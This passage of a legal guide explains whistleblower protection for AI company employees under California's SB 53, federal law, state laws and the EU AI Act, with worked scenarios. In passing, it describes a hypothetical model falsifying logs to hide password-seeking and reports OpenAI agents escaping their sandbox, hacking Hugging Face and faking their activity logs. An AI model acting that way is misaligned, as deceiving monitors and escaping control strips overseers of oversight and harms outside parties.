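Suppose the company dismisses the engineer three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, saying that she mishandled a confidential document. If she sues under section 1107.1, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, but she doesn't have to show that it was the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Records showing that it had dismissed other people for the same thing would help its case. The Institute for Law & AI says a similar shift in the burden of proof applies when any employee reports a breach of SB 53. The shift helps employees because they often can't see the discussions that led to their dismissal.

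She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company before the case is decided. The judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and the order stays in effect if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

The fixed penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is small. An employer can owe up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. SB 53 did not raise this maximum, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

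A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, though Luskin notes that SB 53 does not explicitly grant a right to back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The law also does not stop companies from using arbitration agreements, which can send disputes to a private hearing instead of a court. But SB 53's remedies add to those under other laws, and Luskin says that California employees already have significant rights to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Even so, winning may not make up for the loss of valuable shares or a career in the industry.

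### A false public statement about safeguards

On 20 March, the company states in a published report that its newly released model passed its biological weapons test. The engineer can find a result only for the older version. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

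The engineer can report this to the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or another government agency, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job. There may have been no breach if, for example, the report's author misread a date, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. But she is still protected if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a breach, even if the state cannot prove one.

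Asking the author to correct the statement would help settle whether the error was honest. If the company checks the test record and still leaves the statement unchanged, it will be harder to argue that it was.

Two recent disputes show what a report of this general kind might concern. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) includes a company spokesman's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Both claims are still allegations, but an employee who knew that an assessment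 did not exist, or that a promised safeguard was switched off, would have evidence that outsiders lack.

### An unreported critical incident

Suppose a company discovers on 1 June that a model its programmers use every day has been falsifying activity logs to hide its attempts to obtain passwords. Nobody has been hurt. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but one kind covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must significantly increase catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

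If this incident qualifies, the company has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. On 10 June, the 15-day deadline has not yet passed, but a covered employee can already report the danger itself if it meets the test for catastrophic risk. On 20 June, an IT administrator learns that the company has not filed a report. Section 1102.5 protects her if she tells the office or the Attorney General, even though she is not a covered employee.

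The administrator may have trouble finding out whether the company has filed, because these reports are exempt from public records requests. She could ask the compliance office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies have an incentive to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since telling them prevents needless reports to the Attorney General.

The Hugging Face hack shows how hard it can be to classify an incident. At a legislative hearing in August, a deputy director of the state emergency office said the hack had not met the threshold for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law generally requires reports only for death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

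The second reason is debatable. The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. An employee could therefore have argued that the deception made the incident reportable, if she also had evidence that it significantly increased catastrophic risk. The state's disagreement would not by itself show that she had lacked reasonable cause.

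### A serious danger below the threshold

A researcher finds a flaw in the environment where his company tests its models. He expects that in the next test, models will break into several small firms and do about $40 million in damage, without injuring anyone. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the kinds of harm the law lists, but the expected damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. As far as he can tell, the company has not broken any law.

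If he tells the Attorney General and the company fires him, neither section protects him, even if he is a covered employee. They also do not protect him if he tells only his manager, because the same limits apply to internal reports. The law does not protect him for raising a serious problem early, when the company could most easily fix it.

He should still check whether his concern involves a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the flaw may contradict something his company promised in its framework. Laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices may also apply. Bonta argues in his lawsuit that OpenAI violated them by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If courts accept that argument, employees will have a stronger basis for reporting similar conduct under section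 1102.5, even when the likely harm is well below SB 53's threshold.

### Contractors, evaluators and the public

The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections shortly before passing the bill. This is a large gap, because companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Some contractors may still have a claim. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone working full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Section 1102.5 can also apply to a company that gets workers through another firm. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to consider making sure their contractors also comply, because California defines employees and joint employers broadly. A self-employed tester on a two-week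 contract would have a much weaker argument.

Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Ganz and Koch warn in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a nondisclosure agreement can prevent an evaluation organisation from taking an ignored concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. Section 1102.5 is not expressly limited to breaches by a person's own employer, so an evaluator's staff may have some protection from their own managers if they report a developer's breach. But that would not stop the developer from cancelling the evaluator's contract.

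Neither section protects disclosures to journalists or to the public, even when the danger is imminent. If the engineer sends the same memo to the Attorney General and a newspaper, only the disclosure to the Attorney General has this protection.

### Is the protection real or illusory?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may be legal. Ganz and Koch also call the rights it gives some employees unprecedented. The San Francisco Public Press, which quotes Wiener's remark, disputes that the protection is new. It found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protected reports of lawful hazards, and covered contractors as well as employees. It also argues that SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Luskin expects the law's vague definitions to make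 it nearly unusable for whistleblowers.

Some of this criticism misreads the law. The Public Press's comparison lists reports made before harm occurs as unprotected, and the article describes critical safety incidents as the limit on what employees may report. Under the law, those incidents determine which employees are covered, and covered employees may report the danger of a catastrophe before one happens. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the paper that whistleblowers would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The damage is difficult to estimate, but whistleblowers don't have to prove it; they need only reasonable cause for their belief.

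The critics are right that the legislature narrowed the bill considerably. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to address opponents' concerns, including removing contractors, cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold fivefold. But the comparison with the March 2025 draft in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is more mixed. That draft let every employee of the developers it covered report a danger that broke no law, and it included human-directed cyberattacks. It also set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not make a company's safety framework legally binding. Since that draft, most employees have lost the right to report a danger that breaks no law, but they can report more breaches.

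Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said that protecting too many people could let some use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. But the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing a report on. Gandhi's argument also doesn't explain why an employee outside the safety team should have less protection for reporting the same danger with the same evidence.

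Ganz and Koch are more concerned about how much the law depends on employees. A company does not have to tell the state about a catastrophic risk it discovers in a released model until harm occurs, so an employee may be the only person who would report it. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished.

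SB 53 is an advance for employees who have evidence that a company has broken its safety promises, because it makes those promises enforceable and lets any employee report violations. For dangers that break no law, it covers far fewer people and a much narrower set of harms. A contractor, or an employee outside the safety team who is worried about something legal, could reasonably call the protection illusory.

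### What using this route means for the last-resort condition

California lets employees go to an authority first, so the last-resort condition does not require them to exhaust internal channels before making a protected report. Such a report may break a company's rule about whom employees can tell, but the company cannot lawfully use that rule to prevent the report. An engineer who goes straight to the Attorney General therefore does not need to justify breaking the rule, though her colleagues might reasonably wish she had asked them first.

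An unauthorised disclosure is harder to justify when employees are free to report to the state. If the engineer has evidence of a false safety statement and takes it to a newspaper without telling any authority, she has skipped a lawful channel open to every employee. Even if her manager and the board ignored her, she would need a specific reason to think that no authority could act in time or discover in time that she was mistaken. Whether California's officials can act on such reports is a separate question.

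Submitting a report to the Attorney General doesn't exhaust the channel. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report internally, but it doesn't require the Attorney General to do the same. A month without a reply could mean that officials are investigating or that nobody has read the report. The engineer should ask whether the office has received the report and tell it when the release is due.

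The law may not protect the researcher with the $40 million danger if he writes to the Attorney General, so his failure to write is weaker evidence that he acted too quickly. But if he is willing to risk his job and break a confidence anyway, he should normally choose the Attorney General over a newspaper. A confidential report to a public authority is less likely to reveal the flaw to an attacker, and the authority might persuade the company to fix it.

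An employee who has reported her concern only externally may still not know whether she is right. She should usually ask an informed colleague before considering a disclosure that the law does not protect.

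## Reporting under federal law, other states' laws and EU law

An employee whom California law doesn't protect may have protection elsewhere, but the laws are a patchwork. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, none of them for AI. Most protect people who report a violation of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such protections didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

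### Securities law and OpenAI's agreements

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws that protect American investors. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from hindering anyone who wants to contact the SEC about a possible breach of those laws, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting to the SEC. At listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected investor fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

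Securities laws cover a safety problem only if it is also a problem for investors. Suppose the engineer whose company tested the wrong version of a model learns that the company told investors it runs the weapons test on every model it releases. That statement may have misled investors about something important, so she can report it to the SEC. If the company had told investors that it sometimes skips the test, the release would be just as dangerous, but she would probably have no securities violation to report.

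In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up any right to an SEC reward and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about OpenAI's alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

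Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law offered him little protection. Rule 21F-17 covers a letter to the SEC about securities fraud but not a public warning that AI is dangerous.

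A clause like those in the complaint could not lawfully stop anyone from reporting to the SEC. But an employee who read one in 2023 without a lawyer might reasonably have believed that it could, so her failure to contact the SEC would be weak evidence that she acted too quickly. Someone who relied on the same belief in 2026, after years of publicity about these agreements, would have less of an excuse.

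### Trade secrets given to an official or a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and applies to both state and federal trade secret law. An engineer who isn't sure whether her evidence is a trade secret can therefore show it to her own lawyer before she decides whether to report.

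This immunity partly fills a gap in California's general whistleblower law, which has an exception for trade secrets. If the engineer sends the Attorney General details of how the company trained the model, she might lose that law's protection against dismissal, but the company should not be able to win a trade secret case against her. The immunity doesn't stop the company from firing her, and she may still have to prove in court that she qualifies for it.

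The employee must also suspect a violation of law. A researcher who expects a flawed test environment to cause $40 million in damage, but can't identify any law his company has broken, would take a risk by including trade secrets in a report. He could still ask a lawyer whether he has overlooked a violation, which arguably counts as investigating one.

### Congress and federal contractors

AI company staff can take a concern to a member of Congress, but no general federal law stops a private employer from firing them for it. Sarbanes-Oxley protects such reports only when they concern investor fraud at a listed company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a federal criminal law against retaliation applies to people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, but would not cover a report to Congress.

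Staff at companies with government contracts may have better protection. Gitau and colleagues cite a federal law, section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, as a precedent for protecting people who work for contractors and subcontractors. The law is also useful to AI staff because it covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not the danger breaks any law. Employees may report to members of Congress, among others. A similar law covers Defense Department contractors, which in 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

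The federal law on contractors may be the closest thing in current federal law to protection for reporting a danger from AI that breaks no law, but it is unclear how far it reaches. The text doesn't say that the danger must come from the government's contract, but an employer would probably argue that a law about contractors doesn't cover a chatbot for the public. The law also largely excludes intelligence work. In a National Whistleblowers' Day speech carried by Capitol Releases (2026), Grassley said that the Senate had passed a bill that year to strengthen protection for federal contractors, though Senate passage alone does not make a bill law.

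### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. The Senate bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them, regardless of its revenue or how much computing power it uses. It would therefore cover the contractors whom California's legislature removed from SB 53.

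The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies stealing OpenAI's models would fit this definition well. It is less clear that he could safely have sent it to the directors, because the bill protects internal reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who has the authority to act, and an outside director may not count.

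An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The second part covers even lawful conduct and sets no minimum number of deaths. If a model's bad advice about doses kills 200 patients in different hospitals, an employee could report the company's failure to fix the problem, even though these deaths fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The $40 million hacking danger is less clear, because the researcher would have to argue that break-ins at several small firms threaten public safety or national security.

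Outside the company, people could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill doesn't mention journalists. It would protect employees who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation or vulnerability, even if they turn out to be wrong.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't made a final decision after 180 days, and the delay isn't due to the employee's bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The complaint procedure, borrowed from aviation law, shifts the burden of proof to the employer much as SB 53 does.

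Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years for a claim, but that deadline applies to the lawsuit. The employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days. An employee who waited a year to see a lawyer might therefore be too late to file the complaint and unable to sue.

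An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into arbitration before they sought relief.

### The amendments its supporters want

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, object most strongly to the phrase about failing "to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, the bill doesn't define it, and an employer could present a cosmetic measure as an appropriate response. They also argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This may slightly overstate the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation.

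The wording also causes a problem for internal reports. When the engineer first asks her manager about the missing test, the company may not yet have failed to respond to anything. A strict court could hold that her first message was not protected, even though the last-resort condition requires that step. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would remove this risk.

They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current text, a company that ignores its published safety framework could violate SB 53 without violating federal law, so the engineer would also have to show a reasonable belief that there was a danger. Another amendment would protect outside evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation organisation may test a model under an unpaid partnership with its developer, but the bill does not count the developer as that researcher's employer.

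Equity is a large part of what AI staff could lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer on that pay who is out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counts only salary and about $1.1 million if it also counts equity. Courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts, so the amendment would explicitly include it.

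The other proposals include:

- a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise
- fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and criminal penalties for individuals
- temporary permission to stay and work in the United States for whistleblowers whose visas depend on their employer
- court orders that keep employees in their jobs while a case continues
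- a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC's rule

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 million for each violation, or 500 times the maximum under California's general whistleblower law. The visa proposal may matter more to the people it covers, because an engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job may also have to leave the country.

### Where the bill stands

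The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the groups argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote but fails if a single senator objects. According to Legal 500, which does not name an objector, the attempt failed and the bill was still pending on 5 November. On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had blocked a different bill by objecting to it. That bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to understand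 the technology better first. His objection to that bill does not show that he blocked Grassley's.

Wider negotiations over AI safety had also stalled. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee work on the bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

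Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea. These are mostly plans for investigations and do not commit the new majorities to passing Grassley's bill, so employees can't count on having the bill's protection by any particular date.

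### Federal bills that could weaken state protection

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would mainly require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Companies that don't comply could owe up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

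Blocking state law could take away some whistleblower protections, despite any rights that section 113 of the draft added. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because it applies to every industry. But if Congress blocked SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reported a company for breaking its framework might no longer be reporting a violation of state law. The draft's own requirements could make up for much of this loss, since California also protects reports of federal violations.

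It is less clear whether the three-year freeze would cover SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A company could argue that it would, because the protection is part of a law about developing AI models. An employee could answer that a ban on retaliation regulates employment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze because they expected companies to use it in court against state laws. An employee would have to decide whether to report while the question was unresolved.

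The same two representatives also wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would prevent states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of changes that would let state laws stand if they are more protective. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might proceed without him.

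### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois already protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The protections are in section 740 of New York's Labor Law and in Illinois's Whistleblower Act, whose expansion took effect in January 2025. Neither law has SB 53's $1 billion threshold or its list of qualifying disasters.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026.

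| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| A danger that breaks no law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if substantial and specific | Generally no |
| Belief required | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief | Reasonable grounds |
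| Telling the employer first | Normally required before going to an authority | Not required | Not required |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases |

New York law makes part of the last-resort condition a legal requirement. Before going to an authority, an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. If the engineer worked in New York and the release were two months away, she would normally have to tell her manager first or risk losing her protection, whereas in California she can go straight to the Attorney General.

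New York's law on advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It should help employees there much as SB 53 helped those in California, by making it illegal for large developers to break certain safety commitments.

The EU's requirement of a legal breach can cover safety concerns, because the AI Act makes some safety measures a legal duty. Companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Releasing a model without an important test for weapons risks might breach these duties, even if no American law required the test. The Act is much less likely to cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

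### Can staff in the United States use the EU route?

In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People can report anonymously and still answer the office's follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco can use it to report a concern about a model her company offers in Europe.

The EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may protect an employee at the company's Dublin office but is unlikely to protect someone employed and fired in California. London staff come under British law instead. California's general whistleblower law protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" but doesn't say whether this includes a foreign one. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not foreign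 ones. An engineer who sends technical details to EU officials therefore takes a legal risk that she would not take by sending them in confidence to California officials as evidence of a violation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes a company with a healthy attitude to risk as one that does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about serious risks from its models. Some companies have signed this part of the code. They would find it awkward to fire an American employee for contacting the AI Office, but she probably could not enforce their commitment herself.

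For most American staff, a report to the EU's AI Office is best made in addition to a domestic report. An employee who reported to California authorities and waited without getting an answer does not fail the last-resort condition just because she never contacted the AI Office. It would be different if she had evidence of a clear breach of the AI Act and could describe it anonymously without revealing a secret.

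### Legal protection for going public

The directive also protects some disclosures to the press or the public. A person who has reported to an authority can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months and sometimes six. A person can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it because of circumstances such as collusion with the wrongdoer. These conditions are close to the reasonable-prospect reading of last resort.

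Gitau and colleagues propose a similar rule for the American bill. It would protect public disclosure when the danger is imminent and serious, when reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence, or when someone has reported "through internal or external channels" without adequate action in a reasonable time. It would not protect disclosure of classified information. They argue that current law forces people to choose between staying in channels that have failed and losing all protection.

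The word "or" makes their version more permissive than the directive. An employee whose manager ignored her for a reasonable period would be legally protected if she went to a newspaper without telling any authority. De George's conditions also omit a report to an authority, and the omission is hard to justify when a regulator could receive the same evidence in confidence. Congress could fix this by requiring one first, unless the danger is imminent or the authority is very unlikely to act.

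Such a law would also protect disclosures that met its conditions, so they would no longer count as breaches and the employee would not have to defend them as unauthorised. She would still have moral reasons to leave out details that could help an attacker.

### Does a missing law excuse an employee from reporting?

Suppose an employee in a state with weak protection skips the federal authorities and gives documents to a journalist. He says he would have reported the danger to the authorities if Congress had passed Grassley's bill.

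The last-resort condition requires reasonable efforts to use official channels first, and it is less reasonable to expect a report from someone who could lose a career, several years of equity and the right to live in the country. Fairness matters too, since part of the case for using official channels is that a public authority set them up to deal with grievances fairly. Lawmakers who ask insiders to come forward but leave employers free to punish them have less standing to complain when insiders avoid those channels.

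The SEC, a congressional committee or the Attorney General would receive the same facts whether or not the law protects the employee who reports them. The bill would make reporting safer for the employee, but its absence is very weak evidence that a report would fail. Leaking usually has no legal protection either, so the lack of a law isn't by itself a reason to leak instead.

The earlier calculation about harm and delay can show when the missing protection matters. In one example, the delay did 1 unit of harm and the breach did 20, so a route was worth trying if its chance of success was above one in twenty. Suppose that the employee would also certainly lose his job for reporting, which adds 4 units of harm. If he could leak without anyone finding out, leaking at once would do 20 units of harm. Reporting first would do 5, plus another 20 if the report failed, so it would be worth trying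 only if its chance of success was above one in four.

If the company would trace the leak and fire him anyway, leaking at once would mean a loss of 24. Because he can lose the job only once, reporting first would mean a loss of 25 − 20*p*, where *p* is the report's chance of success. Reporting first therefore brings the smaller loss whenever *p* is above one in twenty, the same threshold as before. These numbers are invented, but they show that a lack of protection changes the result mainly for someone who expects to leak without being caught.

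That person's moral position is weak because he would avoid a risk to himself by creating one for others. The leak might help an attacker or harm innocent colleagues, while a confidential report probably would not. He could also reduce his own risk by reporting anonymously or through a lawyer. If neither would be safe because only two people know the facts, the gap in the law is a good excuse for staying silent. It is a good reason to go public only if the danger is so serious that silence would be worse, and a confidential report is too unlikely to succeed to justify the harm he would suffer for making it.

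An employee also doesn't have to wait for Congress to act, since bills can fail for years and the danger may be over before one passes. But an employee who can safely wait a few weeks for legal advice should do so, because a state law or federal contractor law he has never heard of may already protect him.

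## Telling a slow channel from a weak or captured one

The law can protect a report without requiring anyone to act on it. An engineer's letter to the Attorney General about a missing weapons test may wait in a queue, or it may reach an official with no power over the release. A letter to someone inside the company may reach a person who wants to suppress it. She would probably hear nothing for the first few weeks in any of these cases, but what she must try before breaking a confidence depends on which one she is in.

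A slow channel may act, but perhaps not before the harm occurs. The people who run a weak channel may want to act but lack the power, knowledge or staff. A captured channel is controlled by the people the complaint is about, or by others who share their interest in doing nothing. An employee can observe the signs in the table without knowing anyone's motives.

| Defect | Signs | Effect on the duty to try |
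|---|---|---|
| Slow | Earlier cases took months; deadlines fall after the expected harm; officials ask real questions but have not decided | Use it unless the harm would come first |
| Weak | Officials agree but can give no orders; nobody there understands the test; companies have ignored past findings | Normally use it before a serious breach, for the record and for correction |
| Captured | The person complained of chooses, pays or supervises the reviewer; earlier reports reached that person; nobody opens the evidence | Skip it, or approach it only anonymously or through a lawyer |

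### What each defect does to the duty to try

A channel's speed depends on how soon it can take a first useful step, which may come long before a decision. A state office's investigation can take a year, but one of its lawyers can phone a company's general counsel in an afternoon. The engineer should ask for the quick step, for example by writing, "Please ask the company before 20 March whether it has tested the version it is releasing."

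To know whether the harm would come first, she has to estimate when it might happen, which may not be the release date. A company can usually withdraw or restrict a model after release. But if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the release date becomes the deadline, because nobody can take the weights back.

She is also partly responsible for the timing. If she found the missing test on 5 March but didn't write to the state until 19 March, she can't blame officials for not acting before a release the next day. An employee who knows a channel is slow has a reason to start early and use other channels at the same time.

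A weak channel may lack power or knowledge. A professor on a company's advisory council may be unable to delay anything, but could see in ten minutes that the old test result still applies. Under the expected-loss model, the reason to consult him before a breach is that the employee may learn she is wrong. An official who can demand documents but has no technical staff has the opposite weakness. His failure to find a mistake in her report is little evidence that she is right, but he might act if she explained the test plainly and named an independent expert who could check it.

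Even an office with neither power nor knowledge can record a warning. If the model later helps someone make a pathogen, the company can't claim that nobody foresaw the danger, and investigators will know where to look. This benefit comes after the harm, so it would not justify a long delay, but sending a report rarely takes long.

A captured channel can do damage of its own. The report tells the people complained of who is asking and what evidence she has, and they may cut off her access to it before she finds an honest recipient. Suppose a regulator would have a 40% chance of preventing the harm if she went there first. A captured hotline has a 2% chance of fixing the problem but a 30% chance of costing her the evidence, which would reduce the regulator's chance to 10%. If she uses the hotline first and then the regulator, the chance of preventing the harm is

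0.02 + 0.98 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

With these invented numbers, the extra step makes success less likely, even before counting any punishment.

A channel is often captured only for certain complaints. A hotline might handle harassment reports well but mishandle complaints about the chief executive's release decisions. The engineer can check for this without revealing her concern by asking in general terms who would handle a report about a particular executive.

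Reviewers' questions are another clue. Reviewers who ask how the test worked are probably investigating the danger, while those who ask only who showed the employee the record and whom she has told may be investigating her. A company that worries about spies has legitimate reasons to ask about access, so those questions alone prove little. They are more worrying if a month passes and nobody has looked at the test.

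Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic published its policy, identified a structural sign of a weak or captured channel at OpenAI. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now handles them. Doubts about its independence are a good reason to copy a report to someone else, but they do not show that anyone has suppressed one.

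### What California's officials can do without a breach of law

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public, and large developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. It can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the law gives it no power to postpone a release or order a test. Ganz and Koch argue that the office could specify in detail what developers must assess, instead of letting them write their own requirements. That might improve the tests on later models, but would be unlikely to help an engineer with two weeks left.

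The Attorney General has more power. He can seek SB 53's penalties only for violations of that law, but he can demand documents in an investigation before he has proved any violation. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones, and public nuisance law can apply to conduct that endangers a community even if no safety statute forbids it. But he would need a court order to stop a release against a company's will. If the company had made no false statement and nobody had been hurt, he would have to persuade a judge within a few days to accept a fairly new argument, so he might achieve more by asking the company to wait.

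After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California's emergency office considered the incident below its reporting threshold, while the Attorney General investigated it and eventually sued. An employee who had contacted only the emergency office might have wrongly concluded that California had no interest in the matter.

It is less certain that the state would understand a technical warning. Ganz and Koch, writing soon after the EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, said that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists", but that the Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert. One good expert might be able to recognize a serious report and find outside help, but probably could not repeat a company's biological weapons test.

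### The state's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

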